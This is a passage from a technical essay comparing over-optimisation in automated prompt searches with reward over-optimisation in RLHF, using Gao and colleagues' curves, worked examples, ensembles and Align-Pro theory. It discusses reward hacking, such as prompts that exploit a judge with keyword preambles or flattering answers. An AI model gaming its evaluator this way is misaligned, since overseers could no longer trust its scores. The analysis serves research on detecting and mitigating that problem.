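| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance past which the score is below the start | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Answers become worse than they were at the start once optimisation has gone twice as far as the point of peak quality with best-of-n, or about 2.7 times as far with reinforcement learning.

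Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it up to 60,000. Their curve for reinforcement learning is probably wrong close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Prompt searches also tend to produce smaller gains on larger target models, at least on easy tasks.

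### A worked case

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Take the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. The peak is at $d=2$, and the answers become worse than at the start only past $d=4$.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
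| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The distance grows very slowly with n. This policy's score peaks at about 150 answers, and net harm begins at about 160,000 times as many. Even the 60,000 answers in the largest real test would leave the policy well above its starting score.

### Can a search over a few dozen prompts go past the peak?

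If each prompt in a search counted as one draw, 30 prompts would reach a gold score of 0.95, and the score would still be rising. Thirty draws would end below the starting score only if $\alpha/\beta$ were less than 1.56, and the peak would then come before the fourth draw. So on this curve a short search could do net harm only if the judge were bad enough to mislead a choice among four or five prompts. This is possible, as in the invented search based on Gans's three outputs, where average quality was highest with four candidates and below its starting level with 30.

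However, the number of prompts is a poor measure of how far the answers have moved. Best-of-n picks from answers that the policy already gives, whereas one edit to a prompt can change the answers to every request. Suppose 1% of answers open with a certain preamble, and an edit raises this to 90%. The divergence is then at least

$$0.9\log\frac{0.90}{0.01}+0.1\log\frac{0.10}{0.99}\approx 3.8\text{ nats},$$

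which is as far as best-of-n goes with about 120 answers per request. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, a theoretical paper on prompt optimisation, likewise list among their limitations that a slight change in a prompt can change the response profoundly.

The number of prompts limits how far selection alone can shift the answers. Choosing the best of 30 independent rewrites moves the distribution of answers at most 2.4 nats from that of a random rewrite. But a random rewrite may already be far from the seed. PromptAgent and GEPA also rewrite the winners of earlier rounds, so each round can begin further from the seed. This makes them more like reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the previous step's policy. Gao and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

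A large shift in outputs isn't necessarily harmful. An instruction to answer in French changes almost every word but may not reduce quality, while a small, targeted change can reduce it a lot. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. Even a measured shift of 3.8 nats would therefore not show where a prompt search sits on the best-of-n curve.

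The proxy score may be a better common scale. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against it, their two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and peaked at a higher gold score. Researchers could do the same for prompts by taking the best prompt from each round, scoring its answers with a second, trusted measure and plotting that against the judge's score. The cases Wahi collected compare scores only before and after an edit, so they show that the judge's score can diverge from quality but don't provide enough points to plot a curve.

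The curve might also have a different shape. Wahi points out that a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing by its scores does no systematic harm. Wahi also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who argue that under methods that select among outputs, true quality may improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. If true quality declined from the start, the search would produce reverse optimisation without passing a peak.

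### Four differences between the processes

RLHF changes a policy's weights (1.2 billion of them in Gao and colleagues' smaller policy). A prompt search changes only the prompt, so it can draw only on what the target model can already do. This probably rules out some extreme failures. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and excessive special characters among the results of RLHF that has gone badly wrong, and an optimiser model that writes sensible instructions is unlikely to produce ones that call for these. Its instructions could easily call for the milder faults on Lambert's list, such as wordy or flattering answers.

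RLHF can use hundreds or even thousands of times as much feedback as a prompt search. When Gao and colleagues compared reward models of different sizes, they trained each one on 90,000 comparisons, while PromptAgent typically chooses prompts on 60 to 200 examples, and the MIPROv2 search on moral dilemmas used 25. But the threshold of 2,000 comparisons does not apply to prompt search, because the data serve different purposes. In RLHF, the reward model learns from the comparisons what people prefer and can then score any number of new answers. A prompt search usually starts with a ready-made judge or a list of correct answers and uses its examples only to measure how well each prompt performs. Too little data therefore tends to produce a bad reward model in RLHF, whereas in a prompt search it tends to select a prompt that scored well by chance.

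RLHF usually includes a restraint on drift. The training reward is

$$r=r_\theta-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the one that training began with, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. PromptAgent and GEPA have no such term, and a rewrite can depart from the seed as far as it likes if it scores well. They may not be missing much. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on the distance travelled, whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Lambert disagrees, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues themselves suspect that their result is sensitive to the training settings, so the question is still open.

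Finally, people can read a prompt, which is a more direct way to find a learned behaviour than inspecting a model's weights. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation also described it. Prompts are also easier to repair, though the difference is one of degree. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model or a seed prompt, but with a prompt they can also delete one sentence and keep the rest. Lambert notes that models that have been through substantial RLHF and other late-stage training can be much harder to change, for example to stop them refusing harmless requests.

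### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Lambert's distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation helps to decide when the comparison with RLHF holds. Overfitting improves the score on the training examples but worsens it on new ones, although both scores measure the same task. In over-optimisation, the score improves on new examples too, but it is an imperfect measure of the intended goal.

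By this standard, the comparison is weak for the most directly measured losses. MIPROv2's prompt for moral dilemmas and the Hearsay prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* did worse on new cases marked the same way as those in the search. If these losses are real, they are due to overfitting, and we can learn little about them from Gao and colleagues' curves.

The comparison works much better for prompts that exploit a score, such as Wahi's keyword preamble and placeholder scoring guide, because their better scores would probably have carried over to new cases marked the same way.

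Overfitting and over-optimisation overlap in practice. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a limited sample. Overfitting in a reward model can also cause over-optimisation later, when a policy is trained against that model. Their proxy reward models improved with more comparisons, so part of the policy's over-optimisation came from training those models on too little data.

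Value-laden tasks usually lack an independent measure of quality, so the scarcity of documented cases there is weak evidence that over-optimisation is rare. Gao and colleagues also note that the labels people give can differ from what they really want. Their experiment excluded this source of error by defining the gold model's preferences as the truth, but the error could easily be large in a prompt search on moral advice.

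### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that prompt searches are protected from over-optimisation when they have no trained reward model, as many do not. Direct alignment methods train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The researchers tested three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts, using policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of constraint on drift from the starting policy. GPT-4 judged how often the policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

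The win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When this movement was only weakly restrained, the largest policies often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning and the quadratic in $d$ they had found for best-of-n both fitted these win rates well, so the fit does not favour either form. The smallest policy over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

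Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation in DPO to training data that fit many different policies equally well. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give answers A and B, and the data contain one choice of A over B and one of B over A. DPO's training loss is then lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely. That is true of a policy that gives each answer half the time, but also of one that almost always gives a third answer, C, which nobody has rated.

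This could matter a great deal on value-laden questions, because people often make contradictory choices on them. The effect depends on how the prompt search scores answers. A search that scores them against stored labels would give C no credit, while one that only compares A with B could miss the drift towards C.

For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Both findings are relevant to attempts to repair a judge, and they fit Wahi's warning against relying on a judge's average agreement with people.

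### Ensembles of reward models

A single reward model's mistakes matter less if several models have to agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models and trained five proxies on the same data, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

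$$R_{\text{penalised}}=\bar R-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5).$$

Suppose four models score a bad answer 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the fifth wrongly scores it 3.0. All five score a good answer 0.8. The bad answer ranks higher on the mean (1.0 to 0.8), but lower on the minimum (0.4 to 0.8) and on the penalised score with $\lambda=0.5$ (about 0.5 to 0.8).

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per request, selecting answers by the ensemble's lowest score or its penalised score did not lead to over-optimisation. Selecting by the mean score did when the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles achieved final gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

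Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong and lowered the final score considerably. This suggests that a KL penalty is more useful alongside other safeguards than Gao and colleagues' results imply.

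Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which is easier for an ensemble to handle than real disagreement about values. Random flips affect each reward model differently, so when one model overrates an answer, the others tend to score it lower. If most annotators share a bias, all five models are likely to learn it and give similar wrong scores.

### A general account of reward hacking

In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (April 2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues try to explain all these failures together. Their "proxy compression hypothesis" attributes them to three causes. First, a score compresses many human aims into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. Second, optimisation pushes the model towards the easiest ways to score well. Third, the model and its evaluator adapt to each other over repeated training, which can preserve the evaluator's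 blind spots.

Compression clearly applies to prompt searches, especially on value-laden tasks. A judge that reduces ten values to one score can easily give the same mark to sound advice and to advice that only mentions the right values. Optimisation pressure is probably weaker than in RLHF because most searches try few candidates. Mutual adaptation is largely absent because the judge usually stays fixed during a search.

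The survey calls over-optimisation a "structural guarantee" for compressed objectives. That is too strong, given the nearly flat results for the largest policy with IPO and Wahi's example of a wrong but harmless score. However, the survey's evidence suggests that a more capable judge may not solve the problem. Reward models that reason before scoring did better than others on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used them to optimise a policy.

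### Align-Pro's theory of prompt optimisation

Trivedi and colleagues compare prompt optimisation with RLHF mathematically. In their set-up, a small language model called the prompter rewrites each request $x$ as $x'$, and a frozen target model answers the rewrite. This differs from PromptAgent, which looks for one fixed prompt for a whole task. The prompter $\rho$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,x')\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{0}),$$

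where $R(x,x')$ is the average reward of the target model's answers to $x'$, judged as answers to $x$, and $\rho_0$ is the prompter before optimisation. This is the RLHF objective with the restraint moved from the answers to the rewrites. The best prompter has an exact formula,

$$\rho^{*}(x'\mid x)=\frac{\rho_0(x'\mid x)\,e^{R(x,x')/\lambda}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. It keeps the original prompter's habits but favours rewrites that earn more reward, and it does so more strongly when $\lambda$ is small.

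Their main theorem limits how far this prompter can fall short of a target model that RLHF has optimally fine-tuned. If $J$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the largest possible one, then

$$J_{\mathrm{RLHF}}-J_{\rho^*}\le r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^*,\pi_F)\big]+r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_F(\cdot\mid x),\pi_F(\cdot\mid x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\|\rho_0)\big].$$

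Here $\pi_F$ is the frozen target model, $\pi^*$ is the fine-tuned one, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The term with $\pi^*$ measures how much fine-tuning would change the target model, and no prompter can reduce it. The next term measures how much the original prompter's rewrites change the answers. The last term lowers the limit as optimisation moves the prompter away from $\rho_0$.

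Trivedi and colleagues take the last term to mean that a limited departure from the original prompter can be enough to match RLHF. The formula gives less reason for optimism. Suppose the original prompter is equally likely to choose either of two rewrites, with average rewards of 0.8 and 0.6.

| λ | Probability of the better rewrite | Average reward | Last term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.710 | 0.005 |
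| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.776 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | more than 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.007 |

As $\lambda$ falls, the average reward keeps rising, but the last term grows and then shrinks. The bound is therefore tightest at a moderate $\lambda$, even though the prompter does better at a smaller one. This makes the bound a poor guide to how hard to optimise, though it is still valid.

The theory also cannot describe over-optimisation, because the same reward function guides the prompter and measures its success. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the proxy and the gold model are identical. The theory does allow one kind of reverse optimisation. The best prompter's average reward is never lower than that of $\rho_0$, but $\rho_0$ may write worse requests than the user did, and a strong penalty would then keep the optimised prompter close to that bad starting point.

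Trivedi and colleagues found no such loss in their experiments. They trained two prompters and paired each with two target models on three datasets. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with answers to the original requests, using 100 samples per combination. The prompter won more often in 11 of the 12 combinations, by margins from 46–37 to 67–23, and tied 46–46 in the other. GPT-4 was separate from the reward model that scored responses elsewhere in the study, so this is decent evidence against severe over-optimisation. But the researchers did not vary the strength of the penalty, so the results cannot show whether stronger optimisation would have led to a decline.

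### Which remedies researchers have tried on prompts

Align-Pro carries the KL penalty over to prompts most directly. *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026) uses a related method in a recommender system whose prompts are lists of numbers, not words. Training adds a penalty once a prompt moves more than 0.5 from its starting point. Without the penalty, prompts crossed this boundary after four or five passes through the data, and the share of valid outputs then fell. The paper describes the boundary as a critical threshold, but the curves show only that the fall came after the crossing. Showing that 0.5 is special would require tests with several boundaries. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, since adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse an instruction.

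*TextReg* (2026) applies regularisation, which penalises needless complexity, to natural-language prompts, to stop an optimiser from accumulating narrow instructions that suit only the training examples. It also describes two related methods. DLPO tells the optimiser to simplify, and REMO gives it an external memory and has it reflect on its past revisions. Like the compression step in GRACE, these methods all address overfitting, so probably none of them would remove a short, general instruction to use vocabulary that the judge scores highly.

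To counter exploitation of the judge, Wahi proposes that checks that do not depend on a language model should control which edits a system accepts. A different remedy in RLHF is to collect fresh human feedback during training and build a new reward model from it. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ in the curve for reinforcement learning, four rounds would raise the score at $d=20$ from 5 to 12. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues cites later work in which the gains shrank from round to round. In a prompt search, people could similarly rate answers from the latest winning prompt, and their ratings could be used to correct the judge before the next round, but there seems to be no published test of this.

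Ensembles also seem to be untested for choosing prompts, although Jiang and colleagues and the deep-research study used extra judges to check finished prompts. An ensemble would be easy to set up for tasks with factual answers, where disagreement between judges usually means that one of them is wrong. On value-laden tasks, judges may disagree because they weigh values differently. Suppose one judge scores clear advice to put independence first at 5 out of 5 and another scores it at 2, while both score a noncommittal answer at 3. The clear advice has the higher mean, but choosing by the lowest score would favour the noncommittal answer. A search using this rule could easily end up with a prompt that avoids taking a position.
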